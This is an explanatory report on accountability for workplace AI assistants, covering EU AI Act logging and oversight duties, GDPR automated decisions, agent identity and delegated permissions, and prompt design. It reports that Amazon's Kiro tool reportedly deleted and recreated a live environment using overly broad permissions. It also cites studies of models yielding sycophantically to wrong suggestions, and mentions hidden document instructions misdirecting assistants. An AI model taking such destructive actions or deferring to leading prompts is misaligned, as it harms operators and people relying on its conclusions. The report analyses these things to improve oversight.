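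*Article 12*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the logs to capture events relevant to identifying risks and monitoring the system's operation. It lists exact contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where the logs must record the period of use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. It does not expressly require a benefits office's assistant to preserve the prompt or the documents it retrieved.

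*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that ordinary system logs do not satisfy Article 12 where people and AI work together on high-risk tasks. Typical logs cover inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors, but many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or oversight that nobody exercised. This reading goes beyond what Article 12 explicitly says, but an organisation that must later prove that someone oversaw the assistant will struggle to do so from tool calls alone.

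Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act divide responsibility for human oversight between the company that provides an AI system and the company that deploys it. Article 14 requires the provider to make oversight possible, including by helping the overseer stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking). Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26*, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Putting a name on an organisation chart is therefore not enough, as IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance, also points out. IAPP looks for evidence such as a named reviewer, the authority to decide, a trigger for intervening and a record of what happened when the system behaved abnormally.

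Deployers have other duties under Article 26 that bear on investigations. They must:

- ensure that the input data they control is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose;
- suspend the system if they have reason to think that using it as instructed may present a risk as the Act defines it, and inform the provider and the authorities;
- tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system on them;
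- tell people when an Annex III system makes or assists decisions about them.

A team that does not connect the assistant to a vital data source might not meet the first of these. At the shop, this omission was a costly configuration mistake. In a high-risk use, it might also breach the law if the deployer controlled what the assistant could read.

### When a summary becomes the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Most organisations that use assistants will argue that Article 22 does not apply because a member of staff makes the final decision, but that argument has been much less safe since the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). Lawyers usually call the case SCHUFA, after the German credit agency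 involved.

A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from the credit agency SCHUFA. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

The CJEU held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision when a third party draws strongly on it in deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was too low. Under a narrower reading, SCHUFA could have avoided explaining the score because it had not made the decision, and the bank could not have explained it because it generally lacked the information.

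Such decisions are prohibited unless they are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. Even then, the person must be able to obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the result. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* interprets the judgment as covering cases where people take part but almost always follow the score.

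Suppose a caseworker in a benefits office asks an assistant whether a claimant has undeclared income. The assistant reads bank statements, tax records and correspondence, and writes in its summary that the claimant probably worked in March. The caseworker stops the payments, as she does after 97 of every 100 such summaries.

Much of the court's reasoning applies here. It interpreted "decision" broadly, so the term could include a conclusion about someone's income as well as a probability of repaying a loan. Stopping a benefit clearly has a significant effect. The caseworker's signature would offer little protection if she nearly always follows the summary. If an outside company runs the assistant, the office may be no more able to explain the conclusion than the bank was.

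But a court might treat a summary differently from a score. Because a score is one number, a bank can refuse anyone who falls below a set level. The caseworker's summary may contain ten findings, some helpful to the claimant, with links to the records. The more she reads those records and weighs the findings herself, the harder it is to call the process solely automated. This difficulty did not arise with SCHUFA's scoring, which everyone accepted was automated profiling.

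How often the caseworker follows the assistant is also weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose two caseworkers each handle 1,000 summaries, 50 of them wrong, and each reject 50. If one rejects the 50 wrong summaries and the other rejects two wrong ones and 48 good ones, both have followed the assistant 95% of the time, but only the first has given claimants any real protection. The CJEU set no percentage, and it relied on a finding about what banks did with insufficient scores, not on a general rate of agreement.

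If the office runs the assistant itself, the argument about a gap between two companies mostly does not apply, but a more direct one does. Under guidelines that European data protection regulators revised in 2018, an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 with token human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider the relevant data. On that view, the office's own decision is automated if the caseworker merely approves what she receives.

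The SCHUFA reasoning therefore fits best when the assistant ends with a recommendation or risk rating and the caseworker seldom opens the records, and fits poorly when the assistant lists relevant documents and leaves the conclusion to her. The CJEU has not decided how Article 22 applies to such a written summary. An office whose use of the assistant falls between these two cases would therefore be wise to provide the Article 22 safeguards and check that it has a legal basis.

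The organisation would not escape the AI Act by describing the summary as preparatory work. Annex III covers AI that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for benefits. Article 6 exempts some systems that only perform a preparatory task, but never those that profile people, and a judgement about a claimant's likely earnings looks very much like profiling.

Under the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. The relevant provisions, which have applied since February 2026, generally allow significant automated decisions with safeguards but still restrict those that rely on sensitive information such as health data.

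SCHUFA doesn't bind British courts, but the caseworker's manager faces the same practical problem under EU and British law. The manager must be able to show what the caseworker read, whether she could reject the summary and when she has done so.

### What an explanation must contain

When Article 22 applies, the person can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The CJEU explained what that phrase means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). In that case, a mobile phone company refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment found her credit inadequate. Dun & Bradstreet, which had produced the assessment, later gave her information that suggested she was creditworthy.

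The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. The explanation must let her understand which of her data the company used and how. A complicated formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The national court might find it enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

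Anyone using an assistant therefore has the awkward task of giving an explanation that is both easy to follow and accurate. Giving a claimant the transcript of 14 tool calls would probably fail because she could not follow it. Asking the model afterwards for a plain-English explanation might also fail, because it can produce a readable account without any evidence that the account matches what happened. The office needs the detailed record to write a short, accurate explanation.

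If a provider believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data, the protected material must go to the regulator or court, which balances the interests and decides how much the person may see. The CJEU rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake. A provider's confidentiality clause is therefore a poor reason for the benefits office to refuse to give any explanation.

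Article 86 of the AI Act adds a separate right to an explanation. For most Annex III systems, it applies when the deployer bases a decision on the system's output and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*). The decision need not be solely automated, so the deployer could still owe an explanation when a caseworker reviews every summary carefully.

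*Article 86* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives 2 August 2026 as the start date, and the Digital Omnibus did not postpone it. However, the right depends on a system being classified as high-risk, and the Omnibus postponed the rules for that classification until December 2027. Whether a claimant can use Article 86 in the meantime is unsettled.

The right also applies only where other EU law does not already provide it. According to an opinion piece from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, the GDPR may limit the right's practical effect. That is probably true for fully automated decisions, but the right could matter more for decisions with real human involvement, which Article 22 of the GDPR does not cover.

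### Police reports and senior managers

Since January 2026, California's Senate Bill 524 has required every law enforcement agency in the state to have a policy for police reports that officers write wholly or partly with AI. Each of these reports must disclose the use of AI and name the program. The officer must sign the report to confirm that they reviewed its contents and that the facts are true.

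The agency must keep the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the official report. For the same period, it must keep an audit trail that identifies at least the person who used the AI and any video or audio footage used to create the report. A defence lawyer can use the first draft to see whether a disputed sentence came from the program or from the officer's corrections, which the signed final report alone would not show.

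The statute is more specific than Article 12 about who used the program and what it worked from. But its minimum audit trail does not include the prompt or the model version. A force that keeps only the minimum could identify the officer and the footage but still be unable to explain why the program described a gesture as a threat.

Under Britain's Senior Managers and Certification Regime, a financial firm gives each senior manager a written statement of responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in an area that a manager runs, the regulator can fine or ban that manager, but only if it shows that they failed to take the steps reasonably expected of someone in their position.

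A bank's analysts might close money-laundering alerts after reading an assistant's summary. The bank's money laundering reporting officer holds a designated senior role and cannot pass its duties to a software supplier. Evidence that the officer tested the assistant, set limits on its use and acted on reports of errors would be a much more persuasive defence than an assurance from the salesperson.

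The Financial Conduct Authority, which shares enforcement of the regime with the Prudential Regulation Authority, said in September 2025 that it did not plan extra rules for AI and would rely on existing frameworks, including this one. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee asked it to publish guidance by the end of the year on how much assurance senior managers need about AI that could cause harm. The request is reasonable, because a manager who cannot inspect the model needs to know how far testing and supplier disclosures will satisfy the familiar "reasonable steps" standard.

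### The evidence is often somewhere else

Jankov and Piernot, in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (2026), an analysis for IAPP, observe that the organisation with the legal duty to explain often lacks the evidence it needs to do so. A software supplier, a cloud company and the developer of the underlying model may each hold part of that evidence. Companies often log what enters and leaves the AI service but omit the model version, the prompt, the retrieved documents, the settings and any later processing. If the supplier has since changed the model, nobody may be able to tell which configuration produced a disputed answer.

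The AI Act only partly closes this gap. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep logs "to the extent such logs are under their control", but a separate model supplier may hold records that neither controls. Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs, with an exception for some openly licensed tools. Breaching this duty can now lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. But the agreement is for the provider's benefit, so a deployer still has to negotiate its own access.

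Data protection law gives the deployer a little more leverage. If a provider handles personal data on the deployer's behalf, Article 28 of the GDPR requires a contract under which the provider helps the deployer answer people's requests about their data and allows audits of its compliance with data protection duties. These rights may not extend to a model's version history. EU financial firms have stronger rights under the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which requires contracts for critical or important technology services to include rights of access, inspection and audit.

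Everyone else should ask for the missing evidence by name:

| Evidence | What the provider should agree to do |
|---|---|
| Model version and built-in instructions | Record the version behind every answer, announce changes in advance and keep a dated history |
| Prompt | Export the full text that the model received, or disclose secret parts to a regulator, court or agreed expert |
| Retrieved documents and tool results | Export them in a searchable form, linked to the answer they informed |
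| Settings, thresholds and later processing | Keep dated copies and record who changed them |
| Records held by subcontractors | Secure the same rights from the model developer and cloud host |

The contract also needs deadlines. The GDPR normally gives an organisation one month to answer a person's request for access, so a provider that takes six weeks to find a prompt could make the organisation miss that deadline. Giving the provider ten working days would leave the organisation time to write an explanation. The provider should also stop routine deletion as soon as the organisation reports a dispute, and the organisation's right to obtain records should continue after the contract ends.

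The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs is short for this purpose, because a customer in England usually has six years to sue for breach of contract. Keeping everything for six years, however, could breach the GDPR, which forbids keeping personal data in identifiable form for longer than its purpose requires. The organisation should set a retention period for each kind of investigation, write down the reason and remove personal details that it no longer needs. IAPP warns that many medium-sized companies have a retention policy but cannot prove that it covers their AI systems or that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs.

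A small shop probably cannot negotiate these terms with a large AI company, but it can still save the questions, tool calls, results and answers that pass through its own systems, and dated copies of its own instructions. Those records may be all it needs when a checkout fails. A benefits office in the same position should not use the assistant for decisions about claimants until it can obtain enough evidence to explain those decisions.

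## Setting the assistant's identity and permissions

A small shop's saved searches can identify a person only if the assistant logs in on someone's behalf and the log records who that is. The login also determines which records the assistant can open, so permissions limit what information the assistant can get in an investigation as well as what it can do. People tend to think mainly of the limits on what software can do, because most access rules exist to prevent damage.

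A better model would still have had no access to the payment gateway's logs on the night of the outage. It might have suggested a certificate problem or reported that it hadn't checked, but it could not have confirmed the cause. The monitoring lead chose the assistant's sources and so limited which answers it could support. Whoever sets the permissions therefore shares responsibility for the answer.

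### Three ways for an assistant to log in

Suppose the engineer asks about checkout errors and the assistant searches the order logs. The entry that this search leaves behind depends on whose credentials the assistant used:

| Arrangement | Log entry for the search | People an investigator can trace |
|---|---|---|
| Shared service account | "monitoring-service searched order logs" | The team that holds the key |
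| The asker's own login | "engineer searched order logs" | The engineer, whether or not she ran the search herself |
| Separate identity with delegated authority | "checkout-assistant, for engineer, searched order logs" | The engineer, and the monitoring lead who registered the assistant |

A shared service account is the quickest option to set up. The configurer creates one account and stores its key in the assistant's settings, and every question runs through that account. But *Back to the Future*, a 2026 post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, points out that such a key does not prove identity, because anyone who obtains it can use it. The shop could try to identify who asked a question by matching timestamps in the assistant's conversation history with those in the database log. That works only if both records survive, their clocks agree, and no two people were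 asking at the same time.

The engineer who asks the question can sign in with her own login and have the assistant work through her session. This has the advantage that the assistant can open only what she can open. But the log lists all 14 searches under her name, although the model chose them. AWS's *Agent identity and permission management*, guidance from Amazon's cloud-computing business, warns that this "collapses the audit trail" and gives the assistant all the user's permissions for the whole session. If a table is deleted through that login, the log can't show whether the engineer or the assistant deleted it, so she could falsely blame the assistant or be unable to clear her own name.

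Giving the assistant a separate identity takes more work. The configurer registers the assistant under its own name, the engineer signs in, and the assistant receives a temporary credential that identifies them both. AWS recommends sending the user's identity to each service as signed information, so that the service can apply her permissions without the assistant holding her password. AWS sells tools for this, but the NIST post also calls for agents to have their own credentials, bound to the user or system that operates them.

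This arrangement fails when part of the system doesn't support it. An older log store may have room for only one username, so it can't record both the assistant and the engineer it was acting for. Even a log entry that includes "for engineer" shows only that she authorised the investigation, not that she chose the search.

If an alert starts the investigation, there is no requester to name. AWS treats such autonomous work separately from work on a user's behalf. The record should identify the assistant, the alert rule and the monitoring lead who owns them. Using the on-call engineer's name would wrongly attribute the searches to her if she was asleep when they ran.

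### A token that names two parties

OAuth is the standard that lets someone connect an app to their calendar without giving it their password. Flanagan (2026), in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become*, notes that OAuth has been around for nearly two decades. It works by issuing tokens, which are small pieces of data, usually digitally signed, that a program presents to show what it is allowed to do.

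*RFC 8693* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues) defines a way to exchange one token for another and distinguishes impersonation from delegation. When an assistant impersonates an engineer, the service receiving the token cannot tell the assistant from the engineer. Under delegation, the assistant keeps its own identity and the token can name both.

An exchange with delegation takes four steps:

1. The assistant sends the authorisation server, which issues tokens, one token representing the engineer and another representing itself. It can also name the service it wants to reach and the access it wants.
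2. The server validates both tokens and applies the organisation's policy. The engineer's token may include a "may_act" field that names who can act for her.
3. If the request passes, the server issues a new token for that service.
4. The assistant presents the new token to the service, which decides whether to grant the request.

A token that lets the shop's assistant read part of the payment gateway's logs might look like this, with notes on the right:

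```
{
  "iss":   "https://login.shop.example",     // server that issued the token
  "aud":   "https://gateway.shop.example",   // service that should accept it
  "nbf":   1794449640,                       // start time, 02:14
  "exp":   1794450540,                       // expiry time, 02:29
  "sub":   "engineer@shop.example",          // person the assistant acts for
  "scope": "connection-log:read",            // access the token gives
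  "act":   { "sub": "checkout-assistant" }   // actor: who is using the token
}
```

The long numbers are times in seconds since the start of 1970. Without the "act" line, the token could still work, but it would identify only the engineer, and nothing in it would cause the gateway to record the assistant.

Under the standard, the authorisation server can choose whether to issue a token that names both the engineer and the assistant, but it cannot issue one if the request contains only the engineer's token. Cancelling her original token does not automatically cancel the new one, which is a good reason to make the new one expire quickly. Even a token that names both does not record her question or the model's reason for a search.

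Splitting the work among several agents creates a further difficulty. The server can place one "act" field inside another to show that a lead agent passed the task to a specialist. But Jones and colleagues tell services to ignore earlier actors when deciding on access. The history may help an investigator afterwards, but it won't stop a request that began with an untrusted agent.

### Standards for agents are still drafts

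Several groups are trying to fill these gaps, but none has finished. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, argues that existing specifications do not represent actors consistently across token types. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, add that RFC 8693 has no common rules for preserving or validating a delegation chain. They propose six ways to do so, which differ in how much of the chain each party can see.

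Both documents are drafts submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. A broader IETF draft, *AI-Auth* (2026), describes how to combine existing standards for AI agents. Under its model, a user delegates authority to an agent, and the audit trail records the user's identity. In *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?* (2026), Flanagan reports that an IETF working group has taken up this approach. She also found two unrelated proposals called AAuth, one of which now contributes to work at the OpenID Foundation, a standards body for digital identity.

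The OpenID Foundation (2025) published a white paper on agent identity and delegated authority. Its community group on the subject can advise but leaves writing protocols to other working groups (OpenID Foundation, *Artificial Intelligence Identity Management Community Group*).

NIST is at an earlier stage. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, February 2026) outlined a possible project to apply existing identity standards to agents. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, still invites comments on the project, and its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, lists a draft project description as a future step.

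Neither NIST nor the IETF has finished a standard for AI agent identity, so a supplier cannot truthfully claim to meet one. A buyer can ask which published standards the product uses and ask to see a real log entry that identifies both the person who made the request and the assistant.

Companies are introducing products before the standards are ready. On 1 December 2026, AWS previewed a service that gives each agent its own identity, "with no more access than the person it's working for". KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* sensibly objects that a separate identity helps only if its permissions are narrow.

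### The confused deputy

Security engineers call a program a "confused deputy" when it has more authority than whoever is directing it and mistakenly uses that authority on their behalf. Suppose a temporary worker in the shop's customer service team, who is not allowed to open payment records, asks the assistant why a customer's card failed. The assistant uses a shared account that can read those records, so it replies with the customer's billing address and part of the card number.

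The database confirmed that the assistant had permission to read the record but never checked whether the worker did. Nobody stole a password or broke into anything.

The usual remedy is to allow only actions that both the asker and the assistant are permitted to take. If an engineer can read the order logs and restart servers, and the assistant can read the order and payment logs, a request she makes through the assistant should reach only the order logs. A token that identifies both makes this check possible, but the service still has to perform it.

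This remedy has two limits. When the assistant works for someone with very wide access, the overlap is still wide, and an instruction hidden in a document can still misdirect the assistant. The remedy can also hide evidence. If the on-call engineer cannot open the gateway's logs, an assistant limited to her access cannot open them either. The shop would have to give her access or find a less sensitive version that she and the assistant can both read.

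### Five settings, in order

Whoever configures the assistant should first decide whether it can make changes or only read. Read-only access is enough for most investigations. With it, the assistant cannot roll back a release, so a person has to do that under their own name. If the shop later wants automatic repairs, it can create a second identity for them and leave the investigating identity unchanged.

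The next setting is the assistant's scope, meaning which records it can read and which fields within them. The NIST post warns that agents with broad access may try unexpected routes to a goal, and can do this much faster than people. According to AWS, scope commonly grows when an agent gets an access-denied error and somebody widens its permissions without anyone asking whether it should have needed that access.

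An access-denied error may mean that the assistant tried to go beyond its task, or that it lacks access to a source it needs. Somebody should review each error the next working day and either grant narrow access or record the reason for refusing. AWS advises against reviewing agents' access only once a year, because their permissions can change much faster than people's.

The credential and the underlying permission need separate time limits. A credential for a single investigation should last minutes, since the investigation at the shop took only three. *AWS 強化雲端資安 讓 AI Agent 擁有獨立身分憑證* (林, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, gives two limits for AWS's preview: a maximum of one hour for one kind of credential and a default of 12 hours for another, which is long for a three-minute job. The underlying permission needs an end date, perhaps after three months, so that it doesn't outlast the person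 who approved it.

Live approval works best when it is rare. According to the NIST post, people who receive too many requests learn to click "allow" without thinking. An engineer who has approved 14 harmless searches may well approve a harmful fifteenth action by reflex. It makes more sense to approve routine reading in advance and interrupt people only for changes, showing them the exact action and its target.

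Finally, the assistant's answer should list the relevant sources that it did not read. This setting is easy to forget, and AWS's guidance and the NIST post, which concentrate on access and logs, do not cover it. The list belongs in the answer because the asker usually sees the answer long before anyone opens the logs.

If a database refuses a request, the software can pass on the error. But a source that nobody connected produces no error, and the model may have no information that it exists. Whoever configures the assistant therefore has to keep a list of the sources that matter for each service. Ordinary software can compare that list with the successful tool calls and show any missing sources at the top of the answer. If the model generates this disclosure instead, it will be no more reliable than the rest of the summary.

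The assistant should also give the reason for each gap, because the reason determines what the asker does next. If the assistant had no access to a source, she should phone whoever owns the data. If the request timed out, she can try again, and if the assistant never searched the source, she can tell it to. If the assistant read a source's records for only ten minutes of a two-hour outage, that source also belongs on the list of gaps. In a confidential inquiry, naming a source may reveal too much, so the answer can mention "one restricted source" and give a contact.

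### Mandato: permission as a signed document

*Mandato* (Racioppi, 2026) proposes putting most of these settings in one document that a responsible person signs. The mandate identifies the person or organisation granting authority, the agent, the tools it may use, and when the permission expires. It can also limit a tool's inputs, for example to one log or a range of values, and cap how often the agent uses the tool. The name and structure come from the civil-law contract in which one person acts for another.

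The mandate marks each permitted tool "auto", "confirm" or "forbid". A separate program sits between the agent and its tools and checks every call:

- if a valid "auto" permission covers the call, the program lets it through;
- if a valid "confirm" permission covers it, the program holds the call and asks a person;
- otherwise, the program blocks it.

The checking program uses no language model when it decides whether to allow a call. An agent that passes work to another agent can only narrow the permission, so it cannot change "confirm" to "auto" or extend the expiry date. The person who signed the mandate can revoke it, and the checking program blocks calls if its list of revocations is too old. It records each decision in a tamper-evident log.

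The mandate helps with accountability because it is signed. If an assistant deletes something without asking, the signature shows who decided that deletions could run unattended. A setting in application code rarely shows this as clearly.

As Racioppi writes the rule, one valid "auto" is enough to allow a search, even when a "forbid" also applies. If a broad "auto" permission covers all of the gateway's logs and a narrower "forbid" covers the transaction log, the program would still allow a search of the transaction log. Anyone using the design would need to keep permissions from overlapping or change the rule so that "forbid" overrides "auto".

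Racioppi's *Mandato* specifies its system well but reports no test results, so there is no evidence yet that it works in practice. The system is still under construction, and the paper sets out what later tests should measure. For example, 95% of automatically permitted calls should be delayed by no more than 5% of a tool's typical running time, and every call should be logged even if the checking program restarts. The tests would also measure how often people abandon approval requests.

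Even a perfect version would have only partly helped the shop. It can log a blocked search, but the model would never request a source that nobody had connected, so there would be nothing to log. The design also doesn't include blocked searches in the answer. Racioppi also accepts that a permitted action can still be a bad idea.

### The Cost Explorer outage

In December 2025, there was an interruption to AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending. The Financial Times reported it in February 2026, citing people inside the company. According to Engadget's summary of the report, *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, engineers let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, make changes. The tool chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption reportedly lasted 13 hours.

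According to The Decoder, the newspaper's sources said AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the same permissions. They also mentioned a second outage involving AI. In both outages, the engineers did not need a second person's approval, which AWS would normally require. A senior employee quoted by The Stack called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable" and said engineers had let the AI resolve an issue without intervention.

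Amazon replied the next day, blaming "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It called the event extremely limited, saying it affected one service in one of its 39 regions and prompted no customer inquiries. It added that the same problem could occur with any developer tool or a manual action. A spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer was using a role "with broader permissions than expected", and that Kiro requests authorisation by default before it acts.

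Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". But it had earlier attributed both incidents to user error and said the second had not affected a customer-facing AWS service, according to Techzine's *AI tools AWS cause hours of disruption to cloud systems*. Both statements can be true if the second incident affected only internal systems. Someone who read only the later statement might conclude that there had been no second incident.

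The reply also omitted how long the interruption lasted, and TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* notes that the reply neither confirmed nor denied the deletion.

Amazon's own explanation suggests that whoever created the role and whoever should have checked it are at least as accountable as the engineer, although the phrase "user error" suggests that the engineer is responsible. If the engineer did not know how much the role allowed and could not change it, it would be unfair to hold them accountable for its breadth. They would still have to explain why they used Kiro on a live system, as well as any approval they gave or any decision to stop Kiro from asking for approval. Amazon has not said publicly which of these happened.

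The sources' account moves more of the responsibility to management. If AWS had a policy of giving its AI tools operators' permissions, whoever approved it must justify it. Whoever allowed changes without the usual second approval must justify that decision too. Engadget adds that Amazon's leadership had set a goal of 80% weekly use of Kiro, so managers should also be able to say what safeguards came with the target. The engineers are still accountable, and the senior employee blamed them for letting the AI work alone.

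The two accounts differ on AI's part in the outage, but both describe access that was too broad. Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have deleted the same environment. An outside engineer interviewed by TechTarget thought engineers generally should not be able to run commands on live systems, with or without AI. Somebody still has to explain why an AI tool could use the role. A separate identity for Kiro, without permission to delete live environments, would have stopped the deletion the sources described, even if the engineer's own role was far too broad.

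Amazon then made peer review mandatory for access to production (live) systems. This addresses the lack of a second person in the sources' account, but The Stack points out that Amazon did not say who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers an agent's access. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) reports that Amazon's retail business later went further.

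### The gateway logs again

In the invented case, both of the sources that the assistant could not read belonged to the payment gateway. Its transaction log contains customers' payment details. Its connection log records failed connections and certificate errors, along with some network addresses. The monitoring lead had left out both logs because the gateway as a whole seemed sensitive, but the shop can treat them separately:

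| Setting | Connection log | Transaction log |
|---|---|---|
| Read or write | Read only | No access |
| Scope | A copy containing only certificate and connection errors from the past 24 hours | None |
| Expiry | Credential after 15 minutes, permission after three months | The payments manager reconsiders the refusal every three months |
| Approval | The payments manager approves searches in advance | The engineer phones the payments team if she needs it |
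| Disclosure | In the answer if the search fails or covers only part of the outage | In every answer about checkout failures |

The on-call engineer should also have access to the filtered copy, because the assistant can read only what she can. The assistant has no permission to roll back a release.

With these settings, the assistant could have found the expired certificate by searching the connection log. If that search had failed, its answer would have opened with a line such as "Not checked: payment gateway connection log (timed out), transaction log (no access). Contact: payments on call." The engineer would then have had a reason to phone the on-call contact before she changed the release.

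The payments manager might still refuse to share even the filtered copy, in which case the assistant should disclose that gap too in every checkout diagnosis. The monitoring lead can test whether the assistant discloses gaps in a few minutes by disconnecting a source, asking about checkout errors, and checking whether the answer says the source is missing.

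## Controlling the prompt and the documents the assistant reads

With access to the payment gateway's connection log, the shop's assistant could find the expired certificate, but only if it searched that log. Where it searches depends partly on its standing instructions, the question, and any internal guides it looks up. These texts are part of the investigation, because a line such as "check the latest release first" can keep the assistant from the evidence much as a missing permission can.

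### Who writes what the model reads

Suppose that the model's input on the night of the outage contained these four texts:

| Text | Who writes it | Who usually sees it | Example at the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The monitoring lead, on top of the provider's built-in instructions | The monitoring lead, who may not see the provider's part | "Check recent releases first." |
| Saved template | A colleague who wanted to save everyone some typing | Anyone who opens it, though people often click without reading | "Find out whether the latest release explains this alert." |
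| Question | The on-call engineer | The engineer, and anyone who later opens the conversation | "Did the release cause this?" |
| Retrieved document | Staff in any team, perhaps years earlier and for human readers | Its author and regular readers, but the engineer only if the answer links to it | "Checkout errors after a release: roll back." |

All four texts point towards the release, although nobody decided that the assistant should blame it. The monitoring lead wanted the quick checks done first, and the guide's author was describing a different outage. The engineer typed one of the texts and may never have read the other three.

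The shop should therefore let engineers read the system prompt, with any passwords or security details removed. An engineer who knows that the assistant checks releases first can take that into account when the assistant names a release as the cause.

### Two questions about the same outage

If the engineer asks "Did the release cause this?", the model will probably look up when the release went out, compare error rates before and after, and read the list of code changes. Every search returns something about the release. If the errors began soon afterwards, the model will probably answer yes.

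If she asks "What changed before 02:10?", she prompts the model to list everything that happened in that period, including releases, configuration changes and traffic shifts. The release is then one candidate among several, and the model is more likely to search the gateway's connection log, where the certificate errors are.

Even the open question can miss causes that aren't changes. An expired certificate, for example, would not appear in a record of changes, because nobody changes anything when it expires. A better version would be: "Checkout errors reached 4.2% at 02:10. What changed, expired or stopped working in the two hours before, and which sources did you not read?"

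The narrow question becomes useful later, once the release is the leading suspect. Before rolling it back, the engineer can ask what evidence would count against the release and have the assistant look for it. The assistant may not do this unprompted. *Rethinking Tool Design for Agentic RCA* (2026), a study of assistants that diagnose software failures, found that they used an evidence-gathering tool to confirm a suspected cause instead of testing it. When the suspected cause was wrong, the assistant kept it in 83% of calls to the tool.

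### What leading questions do to the answer

The largest recent experiments on leading questions come from medicine, where researchers can compare a diagnosis with a known answer. In *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology*, Geduk, Çapar and Hasırcı (2026) gave five models 200 dental cases, each in three versions. One was neutral, one added that the finding "is thought to be associated with" a plausible but wrong diagnosis, and one presented the same wrong diagnosis as a radiologist's opinion.

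Both additions made all five models less accurate. Average accuracy fell from 58.8% with the neutral wording to 35.5% with the radiologist's supposed opinion. The models' stated confidence fell much less, from 89.6% to 76.7%. With the radiologist's opinion included, it was no higher for correct answers than for wrong ones. So an engineer who asks a leading question can't rely on the assistant's stated confidence to spot a wrong answer.

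The researchers used the versions available in March 2026, asked each question once and left the optional reasoning modes off. Newer models given more time to reason may resist better, but an engineer in a hurry may well use an assistant the way the researchers did.

It also matters whose theory the prompt contains. Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ROUNDS*, had seven models diagnose 1,035 cases, then told them that someone favoured a particular wrong diagnosis. Every model's final accuracy was 4.6 to 38.2 percentage points lower when that diagnosis supposedly came from a group of experienced clinicians than when it supposedly came from medically untrained neighbours. Most of the models were small, and the wording of the two versions also differed in other ways. In a stricter test that changed only the description of the source, GPT-5-mini scored 64.9% with the clinicians and 71.8% with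 the neighbours.

Typing "The head of operations thinks it's the release" may therefore be worse than typing "I wonder if it's the release". *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) cites a similar earlier finding that models yield more to a user who makes a statement than to one who asks a question, and still more to one who expresses conviction.

The most relevant experiment for security teams is by Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Code*. They gave eight models the same code under different instructions. In some prompts they asked the model to "verify that the code follows secure coding guidelines", and in others to "identify potential violations" of them. With the second wording, the share of real flaws that the models caught in C and C++ code rose by an average of about 20 percentage points, and the share of harmless code that they flagged rose by about 18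 points.

The suspicious wording made the models more likely to raise an alarm, but not much better at telling bad code from good. Whoever chooses between the two wordings therefore decides how many missed attacks to accept in exchange for fewer false alarms. A security manager would normally expect to approve that decision, but someone can make it without approval by editing a prompt.

There is less direct evidence from technical fault-finding. Marozzo and Liò (2026), in *LLM-as-an-Investigator*, built an assistant for mechanical, electrical and hydraulic faults that treats a user's guess as one possible cause and never as evidence. They tested it on ten cases, with and without a plausible wrong guess from the user. The wrong guess lowered its average score from 80 to 76 out of 100, and the assistant adopted the guess twice. Ten cases are too few to measure the effect well, and the researchers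 did not run the same test on an ordinary assistant, so the design may not be the reason the drop was small.

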